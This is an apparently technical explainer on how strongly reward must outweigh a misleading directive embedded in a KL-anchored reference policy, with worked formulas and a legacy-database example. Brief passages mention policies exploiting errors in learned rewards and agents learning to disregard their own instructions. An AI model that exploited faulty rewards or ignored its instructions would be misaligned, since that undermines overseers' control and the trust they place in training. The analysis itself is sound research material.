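# How much reward evidence it takes to override misleading guidance in a KL-anchored policy

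## How written guidance enters a policy trained with a KL penalty

In reinforcement learning, a learner tries actions, receives a reward score for each, and shifts towards those that score well. Engineers who train language models this way usually add a penalty for drifting from a reference model whose behaviour they already accept. They measure the drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A policy trained with this penalty is "KL-anchored".

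Written guidance can enter through the reference policy. An engineer puts an instruction (the directive) in a language model's prompt and penalizes the learning agent for departing from what the prompted model would do. Hu and Sadigh (2023), in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, built such a reference from a fixed human instruction in their instructRL system. Language models are attractive as references because they can speed up learning. Yan, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors*, report that a fixed language model's action suggestions cut the number of samples needed by over 90% in offline learning, where the agent learns from stored data.

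The anchor becomes an obstacle when the guidance is wrong or out of date, because the reward and the KL penalty then pull the policy in opposite directions. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this stage of training, a policy cannot exploit a reference model the way it can exploit a learned scorer, but training towards the reference still fails if the reference is wrong. The outcome depends on how strongly the guidance shifts the reference, how much better the right behaviour scores, how large the penalty is, and how often the policy tries the right behaviour.

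### Policy, reward and divergence

A policy π assigns a probability to each available action. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (Tang, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) treats a language model as a policy that receives a prompt and produces a response, which a reward function then scores. The score may come from a model of human preferences or from a program that checks the answer. For a single fixed situation, we can omit the prompt and write π(a) for the probability of action a and r(a) for its expected reward.

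The reference policy, π_ref, is a second distribution over the same actions. The divergence of the trained policy from it is

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(a) · ln[π(a) / π_ref(a)], summed over all actions a.

The KL divergence is the average, over actions drawn from the trained policy, of the logarithm of each action's probability under that policy divided by its probability under the reference. It is zero when the two policies agree. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, so a 99-fold ratio is ln 99, or 4.6 nats. Trainers rarely compute the full sum. Instead, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, they sample text from the model in training, compute its log-probability under both models, and take the difference. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual method, which applies the penalty to each token (a word or piece of a word) and gives the reward once,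 at the end of the response.

KL divergence is not symmetric, so the order of the two policies matters. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes that minimising KL(π‖π_ref), the "reverse" direction, concentrates the trained policy where the reference has high probability. The policy can drop an action that is likely under the reference with little penalty if it moves to another likely one, but the penalty is large if it takes up an action to which the reference gives almost no probability. A wrong directive makes the right behaviour that improbable under the reference.

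### The objective and its optimum

Training seeks the policy that maximises

E[r(a)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref),

where E[r(a)] is the average reward when π picks the actions and π_ref is the language model's distribution given the directive. The penalty coefficient β is a price, the reward that the policy gives up for each nat of departure. A policy should therefore move away from the guidance only as long as the next nat earns more than β in extra reward.

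The reference policy usually contains no special guidance. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) describes the supervised fine-tuned model as the standard choice, and *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) notes that training usually starts from this same model. Adding a directive to the reference's prompt can make the two differ, so that the penalty pulls the agent towards a policy other than the one it started from. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) uses a setup that closely matches this one. Its on-policy self-distillation objective is reward minus β times the KL divergence from the agent to the same model with extra text in its prompt that the agent does not see.

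The objective has an exact solution:

π*(a) = π_ref(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π_ref(a) · exp(r(a)/β).

The optimal policy takes the reference's probabilities, multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with reward, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. (*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) reads the formula as a generalised Bayesian update with the reference as prior.)

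A short proof appears in *Escaping the Verifier* (2025). Taking logarithms of the formula gives ln π_ref(a) + r(a)/β = ln π*(a) + ln Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

β · ln Z − β · KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique best policy.

*Learning When to Think* (2026) derives the same formula by setting the derivative of the objective to zero while constraining the probabilities to sum to one. This derivation shows that, at the optimum, r(a) − β · ln[π*(a)/π_ref(a)] has the same value for every action, which Tang and colleagues state as a theorem. An action with a higher reward has a correspondingly larger penalty for rising above its reference probability, so no further shift in probability between actions would increase the objective.

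As β grows, the optimum approaches the reference. As β shrinks towards zero, the optimum concentrates on the highest-reward responses among those the reference supports, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes. An action with zero probability under π_ref keeps zero probability in π*, whatever its reward. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference gives every action some probability, so does the optimum. A language model's own output distribution normally meets that condition, but a shortcut in the implementation can break it. One of Yan and colleagues' algorithms estimates the prior from five sampled proposals. If the prompted model chose the right action 1% of the time, all five samples would miss it in 95% of cases (0.99 to the fifth power), and the estimated reference would then give it zero probability.

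The formula also assumes a frozen reference. In Penaloza and colleagues' method, the reference shares its weights with the agent and changes as the agent learns, so π* describes the target at only one moment.

### Other symbols for the same penalty

The literature has no settled notation, and the same letter can mean opposite things. Tang and colleagues and most work on language models write β for the penalty. Yan and colleagues write α. Hu and Sadigh write λ, and keep β for an optional factor that sharpens or flattens the prompted model's distribution. (They also print the training objective with a plus sign before the KL term, although their text describes it as a penalty.)

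Other papers use the reciprocal of the KL coefficient. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets λ = 1/β, so a large λ means a weak anchor. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) multiplies the reward by β, which makes the KL coefficient 1/β. Theoretical papers often write η for 1/β, so the penalty appears as KL/η.

Another option is a weighted average, as in *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Zou, Penaloza and colleagues, 2026), which gives the reward signal a weight of λ and the pull towards the prompted model a weight of 1 − λ. Dividing by λ gives a roughly equivalent β of (1 − λ)/λ, or 0.11 at λ = 0.9. This conversion is derived here and ignores how the paper's training algorithm rescales rewards.

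Comparing a coefficient across papers requires knowing whether raising it tightens or loosens the anchor and what range the rewards span. A β of 0.1 is ten times weaker against a reward that runs from 0 to 10 than against one that runs from 0 to 1.

### A running example: the legacy database

Suppose an agent answers requests by looking up records, and can query either a legacy database or its replacement. The directive is "always query the legacy database", which was good advice until the records moved. Now a query to the legacy database succeeds 30% of the time, and a query to the new one succeeds 80% of the time. Success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, so the expected rewards are 0.3 and 0.8, and the reward gap, Δ, is 0.5.

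With the directive in its prompt, the language model chooses the legacy route, which is the wrong one, 99% of the time. The odds in favour of that route are 99 to 1, and the pull of the guidance is the logarithm of those odds, L = ln 99 ≈ 4.6 nats.

The table gives the objective for several policies the agent could adopt, at two values of β. All the figures follow from the formulas above.

| Probability of the new route | Success rate | KL from the reference (nats) | Objective at β = 0.1 | Objective at β = 0.2 |
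|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (the reference itself) | 30.5% | 0 | 0.305 | 0.305 |
| 11% | 35.5% | 0.17 | 0.338 | **0.321** |
| 60% | 60% | 2.09 | **0.391** | 0.181 |
| 90% | 75% | 3.82 | 0.368 | −0.014 |
| 99% | 79.5% | 4.50 | 0.345 | −0.106 |

Bold figures mark the optimum for each β, to the nearest percentage point. A policy that takes the new route 99% of the time has the highest success rate in the table, but it is not the optimum at either β. At β = 0.2, it scores worse than a policy that obeys the outdated directive.

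The example treats the agent's choice as one between two actions, although a real agent writes a whole query, token by token. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows why this simplification is often acceptable. The KL divergence splits exactly into a term for the balance between good and bad answers and terms for changes within each group. If the agent changes its route but not how it writes queries, the within-group terms are zero.

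The other simplification is that the agent can't control whether it succeeds within a route, so the exponent uses each route's expected reward. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (Brantley, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies a different case, mathematics problems, where the text of the response determines whether it earns 1 or 0. If the databases worked that way, the agent could learn to write only the 30% of legacy queries that succeed. This would take ln(1/0.3), or 1.2 nats, of divergence from the reference policy, compared with 4.6 nats for changing route. By the same formula, at β = 0.1 the optimal policy would stay on the legacy route 97% of the time and succeed nearly always. An engineer therefore has to know whether the agent can learn to make the wrong route work before calling such a policy stuck.

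The reward in the example is also accurate, which is not guaranteed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that the penalty is usually added because a policy free to maximise a learned reward may exploit errors in that reward. A penalty weak enough for accurate rewards to override misleading guidance also lets faulty rewards override good guidance.

### Where the directive sits

The same written guidance can reach an agent through the reference policy's prompt only, through both the reference's prompt and the agent's own, or through the agent's weights. Overriding it means something different in each case.

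When the directive appears **only in the reference's prompt**, the acting agent never reads it and is influenced by it only through the KL penalty, as in the self-distillation objective of Penaloza and colleagues. The agent starts with its unprompted behavior, which may send far fewer than 99% of queries to the legacy database. To override the directive, it must settle on the new database while the penalty still discourages that choice. An agent with no initial preference would already send half its queries to the new database, so the reward would first have to keep the penalty from reducing that share before it could increase it. After training, the reference is no longer used, and the agent keeps whatever balance it has reached.

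**Also in the agent's prompt.** If the agent is a copy of the reference and reads the same directive, the two policies are identical at the start. The divergence is zero and the agent queries the legacy database 99% of the time. Overriding now means learning to act against an instruction in plain view. The optimum is the same as before, because the formula contains π_ref and not the starting policy, but the agent has further to travel. Engineers may also dislike the result even when the task reward rises, since the agent has had practice at disregarding its instructions. (Penaloza and colleagues also train a version of the model that reads the extra text against a reference that does not. There the anchor pulls away from the text, and the problem of a misleading reference does not arise in this form.)

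Written guidance can already be in a policy's weights through context distillation, which trains a model to behave without a prompt as it would with one. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) has a student model write its own responses and trains it to match a teacher that reads a system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. On medical questions, the small open model Llama-3.2-3B scored 59.4% without the prompt, 66.4% with it, and 76.3% without it after distillation. The prompts were helpful, but the training loss contains no reward, so nothing in it would have stopped the model from learning a false instruction the same way.

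Deleting the directive from the prompt does not help once it is in the weights. If engineers use the distilled model as the reference for reinforcement learning, π_ref favours the legacy database even when no prompt contains the directive, and an override has to undo a trained habit. A directive that only the reference sees can also end up in the policy's weights. *When Context Returns* (2026) studies systems in which only the teacher reads a task-specific prompt and the student is meant to absorb it. A very large β has much the same effect by accident, because it makes the prompted reference the optimal policy.

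In all three cases, recovery means that the trained policy gives the new route more than half of its probability. Recovery depends on whether the optimum favours the right route and, if it does, on how long learning takes to reach it. In the example, the optimum gives the new route 60% at β = 0.1 but 11% at β = 0.2, and longer training cannot raise that 11%. The formula for π* does not give the learning time. An agent that starts as a copy of the prompted reference queries the new database about once in a hundred attempts, and those few attempts are its only evidence that the new route works.

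## Finding the penalty above which reward cannot win

Training can only move the agent towards the optimum, which depends on the pull of the guidance (L), the reward gap (Δ) and the penalty coefficient (β). An engineer can estimate L and Δ before training and calculate the largest β at which reward still outweighs the guidance.

### Measuring the pull of the directive

The pull is a log-odds,

L = ln[π_ref(wrong) / π_ref(right)].

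The measuring procedure below follows from the formula for π*. It is a derivation, not a published protocol.

The simplest way to estimate L is to put the directive in the prompt, sample many responses to a typical request, and count how many show each behaviour. If 495 of 500 responses query the legacy database and 5 query the new one, the estimate is ln 99, or 4.6 nats. The standard error of a log-odds is roughly the square root of 1/495 + 1/5, which is 0.45 nats, and nearly all of it comes from the five rare responses. With 5,000 samples in the same proportions, it falls to 0.14 nats. If none of the 500 responses uses the new database, the true probability of using it could still be as high as about 0.6% (the usual 95% bound of 3 divided by the sample size). L is then at least 5.1 nats, and the data give no upper limit.

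For rarer behaviour, scoring works better than sampling. The engineer writes out correct responses, calculates the probability of each under the prompted model by multiplying its token probabilities, and adds the results. The list can't include every correct response, so the sum underestimates the true probability and overestimates L.

Either method should compare the total probabilities of behaviours rather than the probabilities of single strings, because the optimum multiplies the probabilities of all responses with the same expected reward by the same factor. Suppose the model phrases its legacy query the same way 90% of the time, but spreads its 1% for the new database over fifty phrasings at 0.02% each. Comparing the likeliest string on each side gives ln 4,500, or 8.4 nats, nearly twice the correct figure.

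L also varies from request to request, and its average can mislead because each prompt has its own optimum. If a directive's L is 2 nats on half the requests and 7.2 on the rest, the average is 4.6, but reward may win on the first half and lose on the second.

The probabilities should come from the same model and settings used to compute the penalty. Zhang (2026) notes in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* that the software that generates responses and the software that trains the model can assign different probabilities even with identical parameters, because of sampling settings, reduced numerical precision and low-level code. Temperature, which controls how random sampling is, matters most. If the choice depends on one token with two plausible values, halving the temperature doubles L.

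The directive's contribution to L is L minus the log-odds measured without the directive. If the unprompted model already picks the legacy database 90% of the time, its log-odds are ln 9, or 2.2 nats, and the directive adds only 2.4. If it picks the legacy database 40% of the time, its log-odds are −0.4, and the directive adds 5.0. The reward has to overcome all of L in both cases, but only the unprompted log-odds would remain if the engineer deleted the directive.

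### The break-even rule

At the optimum, r(a) − β · ln[π*(a)/π_ref(a)] has the same value for the right behaviour as for the wrong one. Setting the two expressions equal and rearranging gives

ln[π*(right) / π*(wrong)] = −L + Δ/β.

The directive contributes −L and the reward contributes Δ/β. The right behaviour gets more than half the probability when the sum is positive, so recovery needs

β < Δ/L.

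The break-even coefficient is Δ/L. To reach odds of k to 1 in favour of the right behaviour, the reward must supply another ln k nats, so β must be below Δ/(L + ln k).

In the database example, the break-even value of β is 0.5/4.6, or 0.109. Odds of 9 to 1 for the new route require β below 0.074, and odds of 99 to 1 require β below 0.054. The latter is half the break-even value because the reward must cancel 4.6 nats and then supply another 4.6.

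| β | Log-odds for the new route (nats) | Optimal probability of the new route | Success rate at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | +5.4 | 99.6% | 79.8% |
| 0.1 | +0.4 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.2 | −2.1 | 11% | 35.5% |
| 0.5 | −3.6 | 2.7% | 31.3% |

Raising β from 0.05 to 0.2 takes the optimal agent from almost always ignoring the outdated directive to mostly obeying it. Close to break-even, small errors in the inputs change the outcome. If the new database succeeded 70% of the time rather than 80%, the gap would be 0.4, the break-even coefficient would drop to 0.087, and the optimal agent at β = 0.1 would take the new route 36% of the time instead of 60%.

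The rule does not depend on the number of trials. More trials make the agent's estimates of 0.3 and 0.8 more accurate, but they don't change Δ, L or β, so they cannot move the optimum.

Theoretical guarantees for these algorithms have the same limit. In *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) prove how much data a learner needs to come close to optimal on the penalised objective. A learner can meet that standard while following bad guidance. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) notes that an algorithm whose accumulated shortfall on the penalised objective grows only logarithmically may still do poorly on plain reward. At β = 0.2, the optimal policy in the example has zero shortfall on the penalised objective, but it succeeds 44.5 percentage points less often than a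 policy that always uses the new database. Over 10,000 queries, that comes to about 4,450 avoidable failures.

### The most that reward can overturn

Many current training runs use a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 for anything else. *SAGE* (2026) studies this setting with the same penalty. The rule simplifies here, because the optimum multiplies every correct response by e^(1/β) and every incorrect one by 1 before rescaling. This gives (as a derivation)

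odds of success under π* = odds of success under π_ref × e^(1/β).

If 1% of the prompted model's responses are correct, the break-even point is β = 1/4.6, or 0.218. This is twice the value in the database example, because choosing the right route there raises the probability of success by only 0.5. At β = 0.1, the multiplier is about 22,000 and the success rate reaches 99.6%.

Since all correct responses receive the same multiplier, their relative proportions never change. A directive that recommends a clumsy but working method over a better one therefore keeps its full effect at any positive β, unless the reward distinguishes the two. Here Δ is zero, and so is the break-even coefficient. *SAGE* describes the result as probability concentrating where the reference is already dense, at the expense of less common lines of reasoning. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode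 Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) trace this loss of variety to the target that the objective defines, which would mean that correct training produces it even when the search doesn't fail. They identify weak regularisation and equal rewards for correct answers as the conditions for it, and both are common.

A more general limit needs no estimate of Δ. If rewards span a range R, no two behaviours can differ in reward by more than R, so the reward can shift their log-odds by at most R/β nats. Zhao and colleagues state the matching bound for rewards between 0 and 1. The optimal policy never makes an action more than e^η times as likely as the reference does, where η = 1/β. This follows from the formula for π*, which multiplies the reference probability by exp(r/β)/Z, where Z is at least exp(r_min/β) and r_min is the lowest reward.

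The ceiling allows a quick check before training. With rewards from 0 to 1 and β = 0.2, it is 5 nats, or odds of 148 to 1, so no task reward can override a directive that sets the reference odds at 1,000 to 1 (6.9 nats). Reward can also fail to override a directive below the ceiling. Overriding the legacy directive takes 4.6 nats, but the actual reward gap of 0.5 supplies only 2.5.

Engineers can also solve the equation for the reward. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) constructs a reward equal to the penalty coefficient times the logarithm of the desired probability over the reference probability, and shows that training then recovers the desired distribution exactly. By the same calculation, overriding the legacy directive at β = 0.2 requires a reward gap of 0.92 for even odds and 1.36 for odds of 9 to 1. Two success rates can differ by at most 1, so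 to reach 9 to 1 the engineer would have to scale up the reward or lower β, which are equivalent for this purpose.

### Decisions spread over many steps

An agent often has to depart from the guidance repeatedly before it earns anything. For a whole trajectory (the full sequence of actions in an attempt) with one final reward, *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the optimum as

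ln π*(trajectory) = ln π_ref(trajectory) + R/β − ln Z,

where R is now the trajectory's reward. The log-probability of a trajectory under the reference is the sum of the log-probabilities of its steps. The directive's pull therefore accumulates with every step, while the reward counts once.

Suppose a directive describes an outdated procedure of twenty steps. At each step the prompted model favors the old action by 2 nats, or about 7.4 to 1, which is weaker than the 99 to 1 of the database directive. The agent earns 1 if it carries out all twenty steps the new way and 0 otherwise. Over the whole procedure, the preference for the old way adds up to 20 × 2 = 40 nats, so β must be below 1/40, or 0.025, for the optimal policy to make the new procedure more likely than the old one.

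That figure leaves out trajectories that mix old and new steps, which also earn nothing. At odds of 7.4 to 1 against the new action, the reference takes it with probability 11.9% at each step, so the log-odds against taking it twenty times in a row are 42.5 nats. The new procedure has more than half of the total probability only if β is below 0.0235.

The transition is also much sharper than for a single choice. The optimal policy assigns the new procedure a probability of 0.01% at β = 0.03, 7% at β = 0.025 and 99.9% at β = 0.02. An engineer who tried only the first two values might reasonably conclude that the task was too hard to learn.

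(All these figures are derivations, and they assume that the agent's actions fully determine what happens next. With a random environment, the agent cannot choose its trajectory, and the formula for trajectories no longer applies as it stands.)

The penalty for departure grows in the same way with the length of a text. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) proves that the penalty rises at least in proportion to the length of a model's reasoning if the model deviates at a constant fraction of positions. The paper relies on this growth as a safeguard, because a model that abandons its reasoning to produce consistent answers incurs a large penalty. The same growth makes a bad directive harder for reward to override when the directive affects many positions.

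Reward at every step can win at a higher penalty than a single final reward can, provided that the step rewards add up to more. If each new-style step earns 1 and each old-style step earns 0, every step has a reward gap of 1 against a pull of 2 nats, so break-even is at β = 0.5 for a procedure of any length. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) contains a simple case of per-step reward, in which one of two actions earns 1 each time, the other earns 0, and the reference picks them equally often. A path that takes the rewarded action N times is (2p)^N times as likely under the optimum as under the reference, where p = 1/(1 + e^(−1/β)), and this ratio has no upper limit as N grows. At β = 0.5 and N = 20 it is about 80,000, whereas a single final reward of 1 could raise it to at most e², or 7.4.

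Splitting one point into twenty rewards of 0.05 can make learning faster, but it does not have this effect because the total reward stays the same. Each step breaks even at β = 0.05/2 = 0.025, the same value as before. Below that value, the agent changes more gradually than it would with a single final reward. At β = 0.02, the optimal policy takes the new action only 62% of the time at each step, whereas a single final reward would already be enough to make it follow the complete procedure.

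To measure L for a long procedure, the engineer needs one correct trajectory and the model's log-probability for each of its steps, given the preceding steps. Sampling won't work, because the prompted model in the example would produce the new procedure only about once in 3 × 10¹⁸ attempts. Multiplying the first step's pull by twenty can also give a badly wrong estimate, because a model that has already taken several new-style steps may continue in that style and give the directive less weight.

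Zhang adds that some methods apply the penalised improvement separately at each token, using estimates of how much that token improves the final reward under the policy that generated the data. The product of the resulting targets matches the trajectory formula above only if their normalising constants meet a special condition. For an agent that almost never completes the new procedure, changing the first step alone barely improves the expected reward, so one such update leaves that step nearly unchanged even at a very small β.

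### When a few tokens decide the outcome

Many long responses contain only a few real decisions. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) examined this with addition in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*. They trained a GPT-2 model with 85 million parameters to add numbers of up to N digits by writing out intermediate steps, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to add numbers one or two digits longer. The model received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, with a penalty for diverging from the model as it was before reinforcement learning.

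Failures came from errors on a few "critical tokens", where the model had to copy a digit beyond the length it had trained on and tended to treat the number as shorter than it was. Whenever it got such a token wrong, the final answer was wrong too. The original model was also noticeably less certain on these tokens than elsewhere. The reference in this study is much like a stale directive, since it reflects a rule that used to work.

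Vassoyan and colleagues made the penalty apply mainly where the reference is confident by multiplying each token's log-ratio by the reference's certainty at that point, raised to a power. Certainty is 0 when the reference gives every token equal probability and 1 when it puts all the probability on one token. With the exponent of 150 used in their main comparison, a certainty of 0.999 keeps 86% of the penalty, 0.99 keeps 22%, and 0.9 keeps practically none. In the break-even rule, this makes β tiny at the critical tokens and leaves it near its full value elsewhere.

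*Ignore the KL Penalty!* compares the two penalties on a model trained on up to seven digits and then fine-tuned on eight. Under the standard penalty, the probability of the right choice at critical tokens often fell back to where it had started, while under the modified one it rose and stayed high. The main text reports that the modified penalty "significantly outperformed" the standard one, but in a wider test over nine random seeds, reported in the appendix, the advantage was slight and the error margins were large. In that test, exponents from 10 to 500 helped, but training was unstable early on at 1,000 and performance collapsed at 10,000.

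The break-even rule would predict the relapse under the ordinary penalty. The penalty coefficient in that experiment was 5, so a reward of 1 can shift a choice by at most 0.2 nats, assuming the training code does not rescale the rewards.

The remedy depends on the reference being unsure where it is wrong, and a blunt directive can make it confidently wrong. If the prompted model chooses between two tokens at 99 to 1, out of a vocabulary of 50,000, its certainty on this measure is 0.995 and the modified penalty keeps 46% of its strength. That would be enough to bring β = 0.2 below break-even in the database example. At 999 to 1, however, it keeps 90%. (These figures are derivations. Vassoyan and colleagues themselves note that their penalty does not address an overconfident reference.)

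### Coefficients in current practice

Recent work on reasoning models often uses small KL penalties. *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a coefficient of 0.001 for DeepSeek-R1, an influential open reasoning model, and notes that DAPO, a widely used training algorithm, has no KL penalty. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) uses 0.005 for asynchronous training, where the data come from older versions of the policy, and tests values from 0.05 to 1 in ordinary training.

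The table applies the reverse-KL formulas to these values. The third column assumes rewards of 0 and 1.

| β | Used or tested by | Most nats that reward can overturn | New database at the optimum | New twenty-step procedure at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | DeepSeek-R1; Huang and colleagues | 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.005 | *A Comedy of Estimators* | 200 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
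| 0.01 | Huang and colleagues | 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.05 | *A Comedy of Estimators* | 20 | 99.6% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1 | both papers | 10 | 60% | under 0.1% |
| 0.3 | *A Comedy of Estimators* | 3.3 | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 1 | both papers | 1 | 1.6% | under 0.1% |

At β = 0.001, the optimal policy overrides almost any directive with a substantial reward gap, so a run that fails to recover probably has another problem, such as too little experience of the right behaviour. Lowering β to 0.0001 would matter only for small gaps. With a gap of 0.01, the reward can overturn 10 nats at β = 0.001 and 100 nats at β = 0.0001, so only the lower value would be enough for the twenty-step procedure.

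Both papers varied β and found that strong penalties hold back learning. *A Comedy of Estimators* trained two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on mathematics problems, with each initial model as its own reference. In the two setups that trained stably, performance fell as β rose from 0.05 to 1. Huang and colleagues started from the checkpoint where scores on held-out problems peaked, and also used it as the reference. Coefficients of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 delayed the decline that followed but did not prevent it. A coefficient of 1 prevented it, but the model also stopped improving. When they used the weaker base model as the reference, performance deteriorated quickly. These experiments show that the anchor restrains the policy, but they do not test the break-even value because none of the references contained a misleading directive.

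The rule also assumes that training optimises the reverse-KL objective. *A Comedy of Estimators* shows that this depends on how the code estimates the divergence and where it puts the estimate. Subtracting the plain log-ratio from the reward gives the correct gradient, so the break-even rule applies. Putting the same log-ratio in the loss gives a penalty gradient that averages to zero. Apart from added noise, the agent then behaves as if β were zero, and the anchor does not counteract the reward.

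GRPO, a common algorithm that scores each response against others to the same prompt, puts a different estimate in the loss. According to *A Comedy of Estimators*, this amounts to penalising the forward divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), at each token. Forward KL penalises the agent for neglecting what the reference does, and it is far more lenient towards actions that the reference considers unlikely. For a single choice between two actions, the break-even coefficient becomes

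Δ / (2 · [π_ref(wrong) − π_ref(right)]),

which is 0.255 in the database example instead of 0.109. GRPO also divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of responses. For the database agent at even odds this is about 0.5, so the break-even value doubles again, to roughly 0.51. Both figures are derivations that assume large groups and training on the agent's own fresh responses. When the responses come from an older policy, *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* finds that GRPO's penalty also lacks a correction factor, so even the forward-KL description is then inexact.

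Δ/L is therefore a cautious estimate for GRPO and a single wrong choice, and reward may still override the guidance at several times that coefficient. But *A Comedy of Estimators* found that, at β = 0.05, models trained with the log-ratio in the reward did better on both mathematics and unrelated science questions than models trained with GRPO's version of the penalty.

### References that exclude the right behaviour

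If the prompted reference gives the right behaviour exactly zero probability, L is infinite and the break-even coefficient is zero, so no finite reward is enough at any positive β.

Such a zero can come from estimating the reference from a handful of samples, or from the sampling settings. For example, keeping only the most likely tokens, up to 95% of the total probability, would remove the new database's 1% if the choice depended on one token. This matters if the penalty uses the truncated distribution. Zhang's method measures the penalty against the sampling distribution, including temperature and other settings, so it assumes that the sampler and the policy in training give positive probability to the same responses. A fixed list of permitted actions, written when only the legacy database existed, also gives the new database zero probability.

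Some code replaces zeros with a small floor to avoid numerical errors, and the floor then determines L. With a floor of 10⁻⁸, the pull is 18.4 nats and the break-even coefficient in the example is 0.027. The choice of floor therefore determines whether the agent can recover at β = 0.05, though the engineer who chose it probably didn't realize this.

*KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) shows that under the reverse penalty, a combination of references gives probability only to responses that all of them support. Adding the unprompted model as a second reference therefore cannot restore a behaviour that the prompted model gives zero probability. If both models give the right behaviour some probability, the second reference helps. With equal weights, the two log-odds average. Combining a pull of 4.6 nats with an unprompted model that gives both behaviours equal probability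 reduces the pull to 2.3 nats and doubles the break-even penalty to 0.218 (derived here from the sum of the two penalties).

Problems start well before the probability reaches zero. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) studied references that choose continuous actions, such as movements, from a distribution with a mean and a variance. The experimenters fixed the mean at a level that achieved 60% of optimal performance and gradually reduced the variance. As the variance approached zero, the divergence and the gradients exploded, training became unstable, and returns stagnated or collapsed. Narrow references slowed or prevented learning even when their means were accurate. For a bell-shaped reference centred on the wrong action, L is the squared distance to the right action divided by twice the variance. Halving the standard deviation therefore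 quadruples L and cuts the break-even coefficient to a quarter.

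## Comparing the anchored policy with a Bayesian learner that starts from a wrong prior

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which is a probability for each hypothesis. After seeing results, it multiplies each probability by the likelihood (how probable that hypothesis made the results) and rescales to get the posterior. The optimum π* has the same form, with the prompted reference in place of the prior. A Bayesian learner usually recovers from a wrong prior once it has enough data, but more data does not move π* when β is fixed. If β is above the break-even value, the anchored policy never recovers from a wrong directive.

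### The reward as evidence

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence from the reward, and π* as the posterior. Training is then a form of variational inference. It approximates π*, which is hard to compute, by searching for the policy with the smallest KL(π‖π*) among those the network can represent. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) extends this reading to alignment in general, treating it as conditioning a pretrained model on evidence about what people prefer.

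The idea that a reward can serve as evidence comes from an older framework called control as inference. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) adds a yes-or-no variable to each step of a task to record whether that step was optimal. The probability of a "yes" is the exponential of the reward. The learner assumes it has observed a "yes" and works out which actions probably led to it. Rewards cannot be positive, because a probability cannot exceed 1, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that subtracting a constant from any bounded reward can make it non-positive without changing the optimal policy.

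In the database example, subtracting 1 turns the expected rewards of 0.3 and 0.8 into −0.7 and −0.2. At β = 0.2, the likelihoods are exp(−3.5) = 0.030 for the legacy route and exp(−1) = 0.37 for the new one, a ratio of 12.2 to 1 in favour of the new route. The prior odds are 99 to 1 against the new route, so the posterior odds are 8.1 to 1 against it. This gives the new route a probability of 11%, as in the earlier calculation.

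Levine shows that exact inference matches the penalised objective only if actions fully determine what happens next. When outcomes are partly random, a learner that assumes it acted optimally also infers that it was lucky, so it favours risky actions too much. In the database example, when β is small, observing a "yes" amounts to observing a successful query, and success is only 0.8/0.3 = 2.7 times as likely on the new route. That is 0.98 nats of evidence, so exact inference would never give the new route a probability above 2.6%, however small β became (a derivation). Levine fixes this with variational inference in which the agent can change its policy but not the environment's probabilities. This puts the average reward back in the exponent and restores the evidence to Δ/β.

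Korbak and colleagues see a practical benefit in separating the choice of a target distribution from its approximation, because either can fail on its own. In the database example, the problem at β = 0.2 is the target itself, but an agent that still queries the legacy database at β = 0.05 has failed to approximate its target.

### One observation against many

A Bayesian learner given the same directive as a prior belief weighs two hypotheses. The outdated hypothesis is that the legacy database succeeds 80% of the time and the new database 30%. The true hypothesis reverses these rates. The learner starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the outdated hypothesis, so it must overcome the same 4.6 nats as the anchored policy.

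Every query gives the Bayesian learner some evidence. A failed legacy query is 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 times as likely under the true hypothesis as under the false one, which adds 1.25 nats in favour of the true one. A successful legacy query subtracts 0.98 nats. Since 70% of legacy queries fail, each one adds 0.58 nats on average. Queries to the new database add 0.98 nats when they succeed and subtract 1.25 when they fail, for an average gain of 0.53.

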